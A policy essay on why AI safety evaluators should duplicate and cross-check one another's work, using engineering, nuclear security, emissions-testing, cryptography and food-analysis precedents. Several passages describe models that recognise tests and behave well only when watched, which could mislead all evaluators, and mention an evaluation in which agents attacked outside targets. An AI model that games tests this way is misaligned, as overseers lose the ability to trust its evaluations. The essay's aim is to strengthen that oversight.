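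In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlap between government agencies, which reformers have usually treated as waste, often makes government more reliable. He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 had described how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann proposed giving the same problem to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them produced. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* quotes Landau's main point that reliability can grow much faster than the number of units, and therefore much faster than the cost.

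Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of the dangerous faults in the models they test. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of these faults. A third such evaluator would reduce that to 0.8%.

Overlap also lets a customer compare suppliers. Acquisition Talk notes that the Pentagon was paying an average of over $400 million for a rocket launch until a second supplier, SpaceX, offered launches for under $100 million. Britain's defence ministry had no such comparison when it bought weapons testing from QinetiQ. Similarly, a minister with only one evaluator has little idea how good it is.

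But a second evaluator also raises false alarms. The assumptions behind the table are that each evaluator wrongly objects to 5% of harmless models and that all mistakes are independent.

| Who tests the model | What stops its release | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | Its objection | 20% | 5% |
| Two evaluators | An objection from either | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two evaluators | Objections from both | 36% | 0.25% |
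| Three evaluators | Objections from at least two | 10.4% | 0.7% |

If either evaluator can stop a release, almost 10% of harmless models are blocked. A developer would probably prefer a rule that requires both to object, but that rule lets through more of the dangerous models than a single evaluator would. Von Neumann's majority vote reduces both kinds of error but requires a third evaluator.

### Mistakes with a common cause

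Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains why aircraft engineers like to multiply failure probabilities. If a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, multiplying suggests a one in 100 million chance that the part and its backup both fail. Engineers can claim that figure without running a test long enough to confirm it.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause makes supposedly independent checks fail together. In June 1982 a British Airways 747, which could have flown on one engine, lost all four over the Indian Ocean when it flew into volcanic ash that clogged them. The industry had thought losing every engine so unlikely that it taught pilots to assume their instruments were wrong. The engines restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up soon after launch because its guidance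 computer and the identical backup had each produced a number too large to handle and shut down within milliseconds of each other.

People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. They ran every program on a million test cases. In 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, far more often than chance would explain. Some cases were hard, and programmers working separately got the same ones wrong.

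Now suppose that 30% of each evaluator's misses have a cause that also affects the other. Both evaluators miss those faults, which make up 6% of the total, and each misses another 14% for its own reasons. Together they miss about

0.06 + 0.14² = 8%,

which is twice the figure for independent evaluators. A third evaluator of the same kind brings this down only to about 6%, and no number of them will get it lower. It would be better to replace one of the original pair with an evaluator that works differently. If the two shared only 10% of their misses, they would miss 0.02 + 0.18² = 5%, so two dissimilar evaluators would do better than three similar ones.

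### How extra checks can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less safe, for three reasons.

- An extra component can bring its own common-mode failure. A second engine protects an aircraft if the other one stops, but it is also another engine that could catch fire. A new guard might be working for the terrorists.
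- People may leave the work to each other. A guard who hears a strange noise may assume that a colleague is already investigating.
- Managers who feel safer may take more risks, such as opening more dangerous facilities.

All of this could happen in AI testing. If a second institute had repeated AISI's cyber evaluation of July 2026, the agents would have had another chance to attack strangers on the internet. A developer may test less carefully because it knows AISI will test the model too, and AISI may assume the developer has done the basic checks. Two clean reports might also persuade a company to give a model access to systems that the company would otherwise have kept closed.

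Sagan showed that these effects were possible but had no data on how strong they were. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn's 2004 reply, showed how much depends on the numbers. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because they all rely on each other more. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers it by 15% of its current level. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, the whole force has the following chance of stopping it.

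| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a site should have two guards, and six are useless. Under Bunn's, guards beyond the fourth waste money but do little harm. Bunn thought his version more plausible, since many sites around the world employ large numbers of guards. Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. It would also have enough people to require two for every critical task, which would hinder a traitor.

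American nuclear sites already staged mock attacks in which both sides carried sophisticated laser-tag weapons, and Bunn wanted evidence from these exercises. He recommended that outsiders design them, because guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they were shirking.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three effects in *How a System Backfires*. The simulation starts with eight guards at a site that needs ten, and managers hire more as long as they feel unsafe. When some guards may be infiltrators, security improves for a while, then falls before it reaches the target. The managers then hire more people, which makes matters worse. Shirking alone wastes money but doesn't make security fall, although it worsens the infiltrator problem. Extra risk-taking alone doesn't make the system backfire either, but it uses up the safety margin.

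Much of this result comes from Ghaffarzadegan's assumption that the chance of a guard being an infiltrator rises from 0.05% to 1% when the force becomes 20% larger than managers can supervise. That increase is a guess. In the simulation, security stayed close to the target when managers improved their supervision as they hired, and this remedy is sensible even if the true increase is much smaller. Every organisation with access to an unreleased model is another place from which somebody could steal it, so a government that admits more evaluators should also pay for more security inspections.

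An evaluator might also have different aims from the government that relies on it. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who chooses how many agencies to give a task when the agencies may want a different policy. Several agencies can help a leader whose goals they don't share, but they help less if even one of them comes close to sharing those goals. They can also do worse than a single agency, because each leaves the effort to the others. A leader who can take the task away from an agency may not need another.

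By this reasoning, a minister who trusts AISI's motives needs a second evaluator mainly to catch errors. The public has more reason to want one, because it can't dismiss anyone at AISI, and the people who can dismiss staff there may not want to hear bad news.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. The council's staff expected the cars to do well and hoped to show European regulators that strict American rules had produced clean diesels.

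In the official test, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The university's engineers instead loaded portable instruments into a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW and drove them around California. They also took the Passat to Seattle and back. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly complied. When California's air regulator put the Volkswagens on rollers in its own laboratory, they passed.

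Volkswagen had written software that recognised the official test from clues such as a steering wheel that never turned, and switched on the full emission controls only then. Ten more laboratories could have repeated the official test perfectly and passed the cars every time. The road test was useful because it didn't share the weakness Volkswagen exploited. It was also cheap, at well under $100,000.

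The engineers couldn't tell from three cars how many others had the problem, and they didn't know why the Volkswagens polluted so much. They published their results in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. Regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the deception, which involved about 11 million cars worldwide.

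The nonprofit and the university could find the discrepancy, but only regulators could make the company explain it. The European Commission's research centre had measured excessive diesel emissions on the road in 2011, but no regulator had made the manufacturers explain them. Likewise, a second AI evaluator will achieve little if a developer can ignore its questions.

### Two weapons laboratories

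The Los Alamos laboratory designed the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the American government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, after the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, had worried that a second laboratory would divide a small pool of talent.

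Their concern looked justified at first. Livermore's first two test devices, in 1953, produced very small explosions, and one left part of its test tower standing. But the new laboratory was willing to try designs that Los Alamos thought too risky. In 1956 it promised the navy a much lighter hydrogen warhead, which went to sea on submarine missiles four years later. This risk-taking also had a drawback, because many of those warheads later developed a fault that might have prevented them from exploding.

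The rivals also had good reason to examine each other's work. In the 1980s Livermore was developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which its supporters hoped would shoot down missiles. Physicists at Los Alamos found that part of the measuring equipment gave off its own light during a test, making the laser look brighter than it was. Some Livermore physicists had similar doubts, but the project's leaders had promised Washington a great deal.

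The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. Three years later a government task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, recommended moving most of Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos. The Clinton administration kept both laboratories, partly because scientists who could no longer test a weapon needed another way to catch mistakes. Each laboratory now assesses its own warheads every year and studies some of the other's, and the two use different computer programs. A National Academies committee concluded in 2015 that these reviews worked well but that designers needed more competitions to keep up their skills.

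An AI evaluator could lose its direct evidence in a similar way as models become better at recognising when they are being tested. That would make a separate analysis by another team more valuable. The weapons laboratories aren't fully independent, though. The same department pays for both, and both rely on measurements from the same old explosions, so an error in those records could mislead both laboratories. Maintaining them also costs billions of dollars a year, which governments are much less likely to accept for AI evaluation.

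### A public contest to break encryption

NIST's post-quantum cryptography contest, which began in 2016, produced second opinions much more cheaply. Large quantum computers would break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, so NIST invited cryptographers to propose replacements. It accepted 69 complete entries in 2017 and published them all. The entrants wanted their rivals to fail, and other cryptographers could make their reputations by breaking a well-known scheme.

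They broke several within weeks, but other weaknesses took years to find. A signature scheme called Rainbow was a finalist when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed in February 2022 that a laptop could recover a secret key in a weekend. That July, NIST chose four methods to standardise and kept an encryption scheme called SIKE for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, at a Belgian university, broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Specialists had studied the idea behind SIKE for more than ten years, but the two used a 1997 theorem from another part of mathematics.

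Daniel Bernstein, who had helped design several of the entries in NIST's contest, reported in 2023 that nearly half of the original 69 had proved less secure than their designers claimed. NIST would have been reckless to trust the designers' own analysis or to close the contest after a few months without new attacks.

Three of the four methods NIST chose in 2022 depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A single mathematical discovery could therefore weaken all three. In 2025 NIST selected HQC, which depends on error-correcting codes instead, as a backup for the main encryption method in case someone found a way to attack lattices.

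On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that one of its internal AI models found about lattice cryptography. Three of them support the security of some kinds of lattice system, but the main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, so making the problem larger adds much less work for the attacker than cryptographers would like. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the algorithm doesn't break NIST's two main lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but expects the attack to improve. NIST said on 3 December that it was still confident in its standards. The non-lattice backup was worthwhile even if nobody ever needs it, because additional lattice schemes would not have given the same protection.

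AI has also made a second attack much cheaper. A laboratory that can't hire ten more cryptographers may be able to run an AI system for a week. But ten runs of one model are more like ten copies of the Ariane computer than ten cryptographers, because they are likely to overlook the same ideas.

The contest worked partly because a cryptographer who recovers a secret key has plainly broken the scheme. Evaluators would find it harder to hold such a contest for alignment, because two experts can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was trying to deceive.

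### METR's second look at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. SiliconANGLE reports that the threshold is twice the pace of progress before AI began to accelerate it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a public Anthropic report from August 2026 described AI's effect on the company's research as significant but "not yet" a doubling.

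METR, which had close access to Anthropic, read a private version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

An estimate of 1.97 is strictly "not yet" two, but nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%, and readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the estimate was. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published this, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the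 threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, more than on what it had observed in current ones.

METR also made its own estimate for October. Most of the staff involved thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A composite of many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. The comparison could understate the total acceleration if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, or overstate the later improvement if Anthropic merely had a slow stretch before then.

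An outsider without METR's access might have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could support the view that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that view much harder to defend.

Yet METR was mostly checking how Anthropic had interpreted its own data. It neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so if Anthropic's benchmark scores were wrong, METR would probably have repeated the error. Its other recent reviews had the same limitation. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself over ten working days. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's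 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report.

A second reading of the same evidence takes little work, and in November it uncovered something important. It can reveal overconfidence, bad reasoning or a public summary that leaves out an unfavorable number. METR would have to rerun a random sample of the benchmarks to catch bad data as well. News coverage adds no further check, because stories like Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which brought the finding to a wide audience, depend on METR's single assessment.

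### What AI evaluators have in common

AI evaluators are less independent than they appear. METR works with AISI, belongs to a consortium that NIST set up and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Developers give it access to their models and supply some of its computing power. These connections help the organisations learn from one another, but they could also cause them all to be wrong at once.

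- **Software.** An error in Inspect could affect every institute that uses it.
- **Access.** If a developer gives two evaluators the same faulty version of a model, or the same misleading data, both may reach the same wrong conclusion.
- **AI graders.** Many evaluators use language models to score answers. In 2025 Kim and colleagues found, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions.
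- **Staff.** Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, both worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Former colleagues may worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones.
- **Funders.** Several nonprofits depend on a few donors, who may all find the same subject uninteresting.
- **Test-aware models.** A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test can mislead every evaluator, however different they are in other ways.

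Developers have the same difficulty with their own checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That may be a good way to find gaps in an argument, but if Claude were misaligned, its review would be misleading in the cases where an independent opinion mattered most.

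Evaluators could measure how often they miss the same faults. An outside group could plant faults in 100 models and give them to two evaluators, much as Bunn wanted outsiders to design the mock attacks. If each evaluator misses the faults in 20 models, chance alone would lead both to miss about four of the same models. If they both miss eight, they probably share a weakness, since independent evaluators would have eight or more misses in common only about 2% of the time. The exercise would have to include several kinds of fault, since two teams may make independent mistakes about cyberattacks but the same mistakes about deception.

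### Choosing what to duplicate

Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish duplication that comes from an organization's wish to grow from duplication that protects against failure. People often confuse the two when they argue about military waste. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each built a medium-range missile, and a general said the missiles were as alike as a Ford and a Chevrolet. Blanken and Lepore attribute that overlap largely to each service's wish to expand. They contrast it with America's bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, each of which could devastate the Soviet Union on its own. An attack or technical fault that disabled one of the three would probably leave the others working.

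The difference matters just as much for a budget. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous fault, and one evaluator misses ten of them. A second evaluator that missed only four of those ten would prevent six dangerous releases. Testing all 1,000 models again at £500,000 each would cost £500 million, and 45 extra false alarms, at £2 million each in delays, would add £90 million. That is about £100 million for each release prevented. An evaluator that missed nine of the same ten would prevent only one release, at a cost of £500 million even if it raised no false alarms. These prices are invented, but the similarity between evaluators has a large effect on the result at almost any price.

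A task is worth doing twice when missing a fault would cause serious or irreversible harm and the second institution can reach its answer by a different method. If the second institution can only repeat earlier work, the money should usually go to work that nobody is doing.

| Task | Do it twice? | Who should do what |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a model could help make a biological weapon | Yes | AISI and a second team with security clearance each write their own tasks |
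| Test whether a model behaves well when nobody is checking | Yes | One team stages tests, while another studies records of ordinary use |
| Decide whether a developer has crossed a safety threshold | Yes | An outsider reads the original data and reruns a sample of the scores |
| Run agents with internet access and no safeguards | Usually not | One secure laboratory runs the test, and others analyse its records |
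| Check that a model refuses a standard list of requests | In part | One firm tests every model, and AISI repeats a random tenth |
| Prove a theorem about debate | Not the proof | A computer checks the steps, and a second group questions the assumptions |

Each institution should have a written list of its responsibilities, so that neither can assume the other has done the basic checks. Both should also write down their conclusions before comparing them. Otherwise, a junior analyst who knows that AISI has found nothing may dismiss an odd result as a mistake, and the government will have paid for a second evaluation that adds little to the first.

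## Settling disagreements between evaluators

Two evaluators who write down their conclusions before comparing them will sometimes disagree. Without a procedure agreed in advance, a minister in a hurry can choose the more convenient answer. The National Academy committee that judged the tests of AD-X2, a battery additive, began work only after a director had nearly lost his job over the dispute. Standards laboratories and food analysts, by contrast, have procedures ready before a dispute starts. The laboratories measure the same object and compare results, while food analysts can send part of a disputed sample to a referee.

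### How standards laboratories compare results

A manufacturer whose scales have a British calibration certificate does not want to pay for another one in Japan. In 1999 the directors of measurement institutes from 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise one another's certificates. By January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021), a notice from BIPM, the international bureau that looks after the metric system. NSAI's *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)* explains that recognition depends on international comparisons of how closely the institutes' standards match.

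In a typical comparison, one laboratory sends the same object, such as a steel weight, to each of the others in turn. Each laboratory measures it and reports a value and an uncertainty before seeing anyone else's result. The first laboratory measures the weight again at the end, since a scratch in transit could have changed it. The participants calculate a reference value, often an average in which more precise results count for more, and publish how far each laboratory's result was from it. A laboratory that was off by more than its stated uncertainty has to find its mistake or state a larger uncertainty on its certificates.

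To compare two laboratories directly, a statistician divides the difference between their results by their combined uncertainty:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their uncertainties, stated so that each range should include the true value 95% of the time. Frahm and Wright, in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, say the most common test of a laboratory's result is whether the value is 1 or less. A value above 1 signals a real disagreement, so at least one result, or its stated uncertainty, is probably wrong.

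Suppose one institute scores an AI model at 42 ± 5 and another scores it at 55 ± 6. Then

E = 13 / √(5² + 6²) = 13 / 7.8 ≈ 1.7,

so the institutes should look for a difference in their methods. But the answer depends on what they mean by ±. Many AI researchers report one standard error, which gives a range that includes the true value only about 68% of the time. If 5 and 6 are standard errors, the institutes have to double them before using the formula, and E falls to 0.8.

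Evaluators can also hide a disagreement by overstating their uncertainty. If both institutes had reported ± 10, E would be 0.9. Standards laboratories have a reason not to do this, because their customers want precise certificates. A government could give AI evaluators a similar reason by setting the largest uncertainty it will accept. It should also expect some false alarms. Ten institutes form 45 pairs, and about two would have an E above 1 by chance even if every institute had measured correctly.

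The formula can't show which laboratory is wrong. A reference value helps, but BIPM guidance allows laboratories to omit it for technical reasons and report only the differences between pairs of laboratories. AI evaluators should usually do the same, because nobody knows a model's true score, and the average of a good test and a bad one may be less informative than the good test alone.

### The third part of the sample

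Parliament passed its first law against adulterated food in 1860, and in 1872 it provided for public analysts to test food. A parliamentary committee proposed a central referee in 1874, and the Sale of Food and Drugs Act gave the job to the government's own chemists in 1875. Braybrook, who is now the Government Chemist, recounts this history in *The Government Chemist* (2025).

An official who takes a formal sample of food normally divides it into three parts, according to Food Safety News' *Government Chemist sees cases reduce because of pandemic* (2021). One part goes to the authority's analyst, and the trader may send another to its own analyst. If the two results conflict, the Government Chemist examines the third part and gives an independent opinion on the measurement and its interpretation. Because the parts come from the same sample, neither side can easily claim that the other tested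 different food.

The government privatised the laboratory in 1996, and it is now part of a company, LGC, which also does commercial work for the food industry. The referee's duty continued after the sale because the law assigns it to the Government Chemist and the state kept paying for it. The Government Chemist's annual review (2025) describes other safeguards. Staff who work on disputes have separately defined roles. A second scientist watches the important steps, statisticians check the data, and only the Government Chemist or a deputy can approve the final certificate. A panel drawn from regulators, companies, consumer groups and universities oversees the programme.

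Few disputes reach the referee. Seven cases arrived in the 12 months to mid-2021, fewer than usual because of the pandemic. The Government Chemist reported that the number fell during 2023, after a flurry of cases when the pandemic ended. It rose again in 2024, and the review for that year describes six cases.

| Product | Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen okra | A pesticide, acephate (limit 0.01 mg/kg) | 0.021 mg/kg, over the limit |
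| Basmati rice | A mould toxin, aflatoxin B1 (limit 2.0 μg/kg) | 2.30 μg/kg, over the limit |
| Basmati rice | A pesticide, propiconazole (limit 0.01 mg/kg) | Below 0.004 mg/kg, reported as not detected |
| Melamine bowls | Formaldehyde released into food | Within the limit, but failed because the release rose between the first and second tests |
| Passion fruit | A pesticide, bifenazate | The official laboratory found its own calculation error before the referee began |
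| Jelly pieces for bubble tea | A banned thickener and the risk of choking | Still open when the review appeared |

In the okra case, the referee's measurement, allowing for uncertainty, ranged from 0.013 to 0.030 mg/kg, all above the legal limit. The rules for aflatoxin require officials to reject a consignment only if it exceeds the limit beyond reasonable doubt, after allowing for uncertainty. The referee can settle the dispute by measuring because the law already specifies which results justify rejection. AI evaluators seldom have such a limit, and without one, even a perfect measurement of how often a model completes a cyberattack would not settle whether a company may release the model.

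The referee also needs enough material. In a recent dispute over vodka, staff didn't check for methanol because too little of the sample was left, according to minutes published by the Government Chemist (2026).

### What happened when AI institutes tested the same models

The AI institutes have tried comparison, the first of these procedures. Ten of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They have published three joint exercises, the latest in July 2025.

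| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading questions and a test in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and the UK, with reruns by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, and cyberattacks |
| July 2025 | Singapore, the UK, the EU and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea | Unnamed open and closed models | Agents facing fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and cyberattacks |

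The first exercise most resembled a standards laboratory's comparison. Llama scored 89.9% on the maths problems in the Singaporean institute's test, 94.8% in the British institute's and 96.4% in the American institute's. The three institutes shared their code and the model's outputs, and found that their software extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after it corrected for these differences.

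The reading test produced a larger gap, which wasn't due to a mistake. Britain scored the model at 73.3 ± 0.4, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7 ± 0.3. The American team had told the model to reason before answering and spent extra time improving the prompt. The published uncertainties are about the size of one standard error for a test this long, so they probably need doubling. With doubled uncertainties, E for the British and American results is 9.4. The published uncertainties apparently covered chance in the choice of questions but not the choice of prompt. If the institutes had wanted to describe the model's reading ability under any reasonable prompt, ± 5 would have been more realistic.

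By the same method, the British and American maths scores give an E of about 1.0, even after the correction. The true disagreement may be greater, because the institutes used the same questions and any luck in choosing them affected all the scores alike. The worked examples in the prompts could explain the remaining gap. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples and their scores differed by 0.2 points, while Britain used different examples.

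For the second exercise, the institutes agreed on the cyber prompts before they started, which saved time later. They had more trouble with grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) recommends more detailed grading rules but says some subjectivity is inevitable.

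The third exercise moved on to agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes had two models attempt 119 hacking tasks, ten times each, while changing one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the limit on how much text the agent could process hardly helped. Making the models' choices more random lowered one model's success rate. The choice of task set mattered most, because one set was much harder than the other.

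Faults in the tests caused some failures regardless of the models' skill. One exercise told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. These faults probably lowered the agents' scores, but by an unknown amount, because the agents could still have solved those exercises another way.

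UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* compared how two AI judges and human graders assessed whether agents had behaved safely in tests on fraud and data leaks. The judges disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. When an agent started on a criminal request and then paused to ask a question, the humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI judges passed it because the crime was incomplete. The humans also disagreed among themselves about borderline tasks, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor.

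Some members could not have contested a score. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and chose the scoring method. Kiswahili was also among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada preferred this arrangement. Either way, an institute that can't rerun a test can only question the result, so Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and the right to publish separately.

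### Why an AI model is harder to compare than a weight

The joint exercises mostly used models with downloadable weights, which every institute can copy exactly. A model that evaluators reach through a developer's online service may change between two tests without their knowledge. To check for this, evaluators could test the model on a fixed set of tasks at the start and again at the end, just as the standards laboratories measure an object twice. The check isn't very sensitive, though. If a model succeeds about half the time, evaluators would need about 770 attempts at the start and 770 at the end to distinguish a change of five percentage points from chance.

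Results also vary between identical runs. On the easier set of 79 hacking exercises, one model had both successes and failures on 45 exercises, and the other model did on 39. Suppose two institutes each give the same agent ten attempts at a task it has a 50% chance of solving on each attempt. Their results will differ by at least four successes about one time in nine, even if neither institute makes an error. A referee who ran another ten attempts might agree with either of them.

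Better statistics can deal with that problem, but many disputes are about what a result means. AISI and Anthropic shared their findings on the July 2026 incident and still couldn't say whether newer models had behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test. *Best Practice* (2026), the first guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find the most a model can do. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, or how to test agents and the way a model tends to behave. UK AISI says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

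In some disputes, evaluators should believe the more worrying result once someone has confirmed it. If one institute gets a model to complete a cyberattack and another doesn't, averaging the two results would make the model look safer merely because one institute tested it badly. If one evaluator has a genuine record of a model deceiving its operator, another evaluator's hundred runs without deception show only that it doesn't happen every time. The evaluators may still disagree about how often it happens, but they can measure that.

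### What a referee for AI evaluations would need

An AI referee would need an equivalent of the third part of the sample. The developer would have to keep a frozen copy of the model, including its settings, safety filters and the software that connects it to tools. The evaluators would store a copy of the test environment and complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning where they had access to it. They should also set aside some tasks that neither side has used, because without them the referee could only repeat a disputed test.

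The referee should start with the simplest checks. The passion fruit dispute ended when a laboratory found an error in its own arithmetic, and the largest gap in the maths scores disappeared once the institutes had read one another's code. If such checks don't settle the disagreement, each evaluator can run the other's test. Where the two sides disagree about what a model did, people who don't know which side produced a transcript can regrade it. The referee would need to run the reserved tasks on the frozen model only if these steps failed.

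The evaluators may still disagree about why a model behaved as it did. The referee could then publish the facts both sides accept and name the experiment most likely to decide between their explanations. In the July case, only Anthropic could supply the versions of its model that such an experiment needs. To obtain them, the referee would need legal power or a contract the developer had signed before the dispute. It would also need a deadline, perhaps 14 days, and a rule about whether a release must wait. A minister or regulator should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because more testing can't answer that question.

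AISI could referee a dispute between a developer and a private testing firm, but not one about its own results. A standards laboratory such as NPL would be more neutral, though it would have to hire people who understand AI agents and keep them busy between disputes. The Government Chemist gets only a handful of cases a year, too few to occupy its staff, so they spend the rest of their time developing new methods and giving advice. They answered 49 requests for advice in 2024.

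Existing laws and proposals cover parts of the job. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But a developer in dispute with the Commission might not see those experts as neutral. In 2022, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues discussed an oversight board for AI auditors, similar to the one that supervises American accounting firms. Such a board could discipline a careless auditor, but it would not normally repeat a disputed test. METR's review of the July incident is closer to refereeing, since METR is examining another organisation's records. But AISI chose METR after the incident, METR works with both AISI and Anthropic, and neither of them has to accept its findings.

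## Finding work that nobody does, and moving work as it matures

If nobody has tested for a danger, a referee has no results to compare, and a minister may mistake the lack of results for a sign of safety. Such gaps arise when the only institution allowed to do the work fails, when several institutions each think the work belongs to another, or when one gatekeeper rejects an idea that cannot be taken elsewhere.

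### A test that only one agency could supply

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually makes the first US test for a new disease because it is often the first to get samples. It began work on a coronavirus test soon after the virus's genome was published on 12 January 2020. On 4 February the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, authorised the CDC's version. The FDA authorised no other test until 29 February, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022).

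CDC made the test available to 115 public health and military laboratories. Ten had reported faults by 10 February, and 26 had by 12 February. The test was designed to detect three stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3, but the N3 part gave positive signals when no virus was present. CDC had included N3 partly as a backup in case the virus mutated. The false signals stopped many laboratories from using the test, and the FDA didn't let them drop N3 until 26 February.

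According to AAMC's *Coronavirus testing*, Stanford and the universities of Washington and North Carolina had developed their own tests by the middle or end of the month but couldn't use them on patients. On 18 February, CDC's *Reminder* (2020) warned laboratories that they needed FDA authorisation before using any test other than CDC's. More than 100 laboratory directors and colleagues complained to Congress that the process was much stricter than for any other virus. The FDA told Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, to send paper copies of an application to Maryland by courier. Some laboratories didn't know they could apply.

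The FDA was slow to notice the shortage because it dealt with test developers and had little contact with the laboratories using the tests. It assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing. On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that only seven were, but said that these and the CDC's own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. Eight days later the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start testing first and apply afterwards. Seven did so within a week, and 245 had by 11 May.

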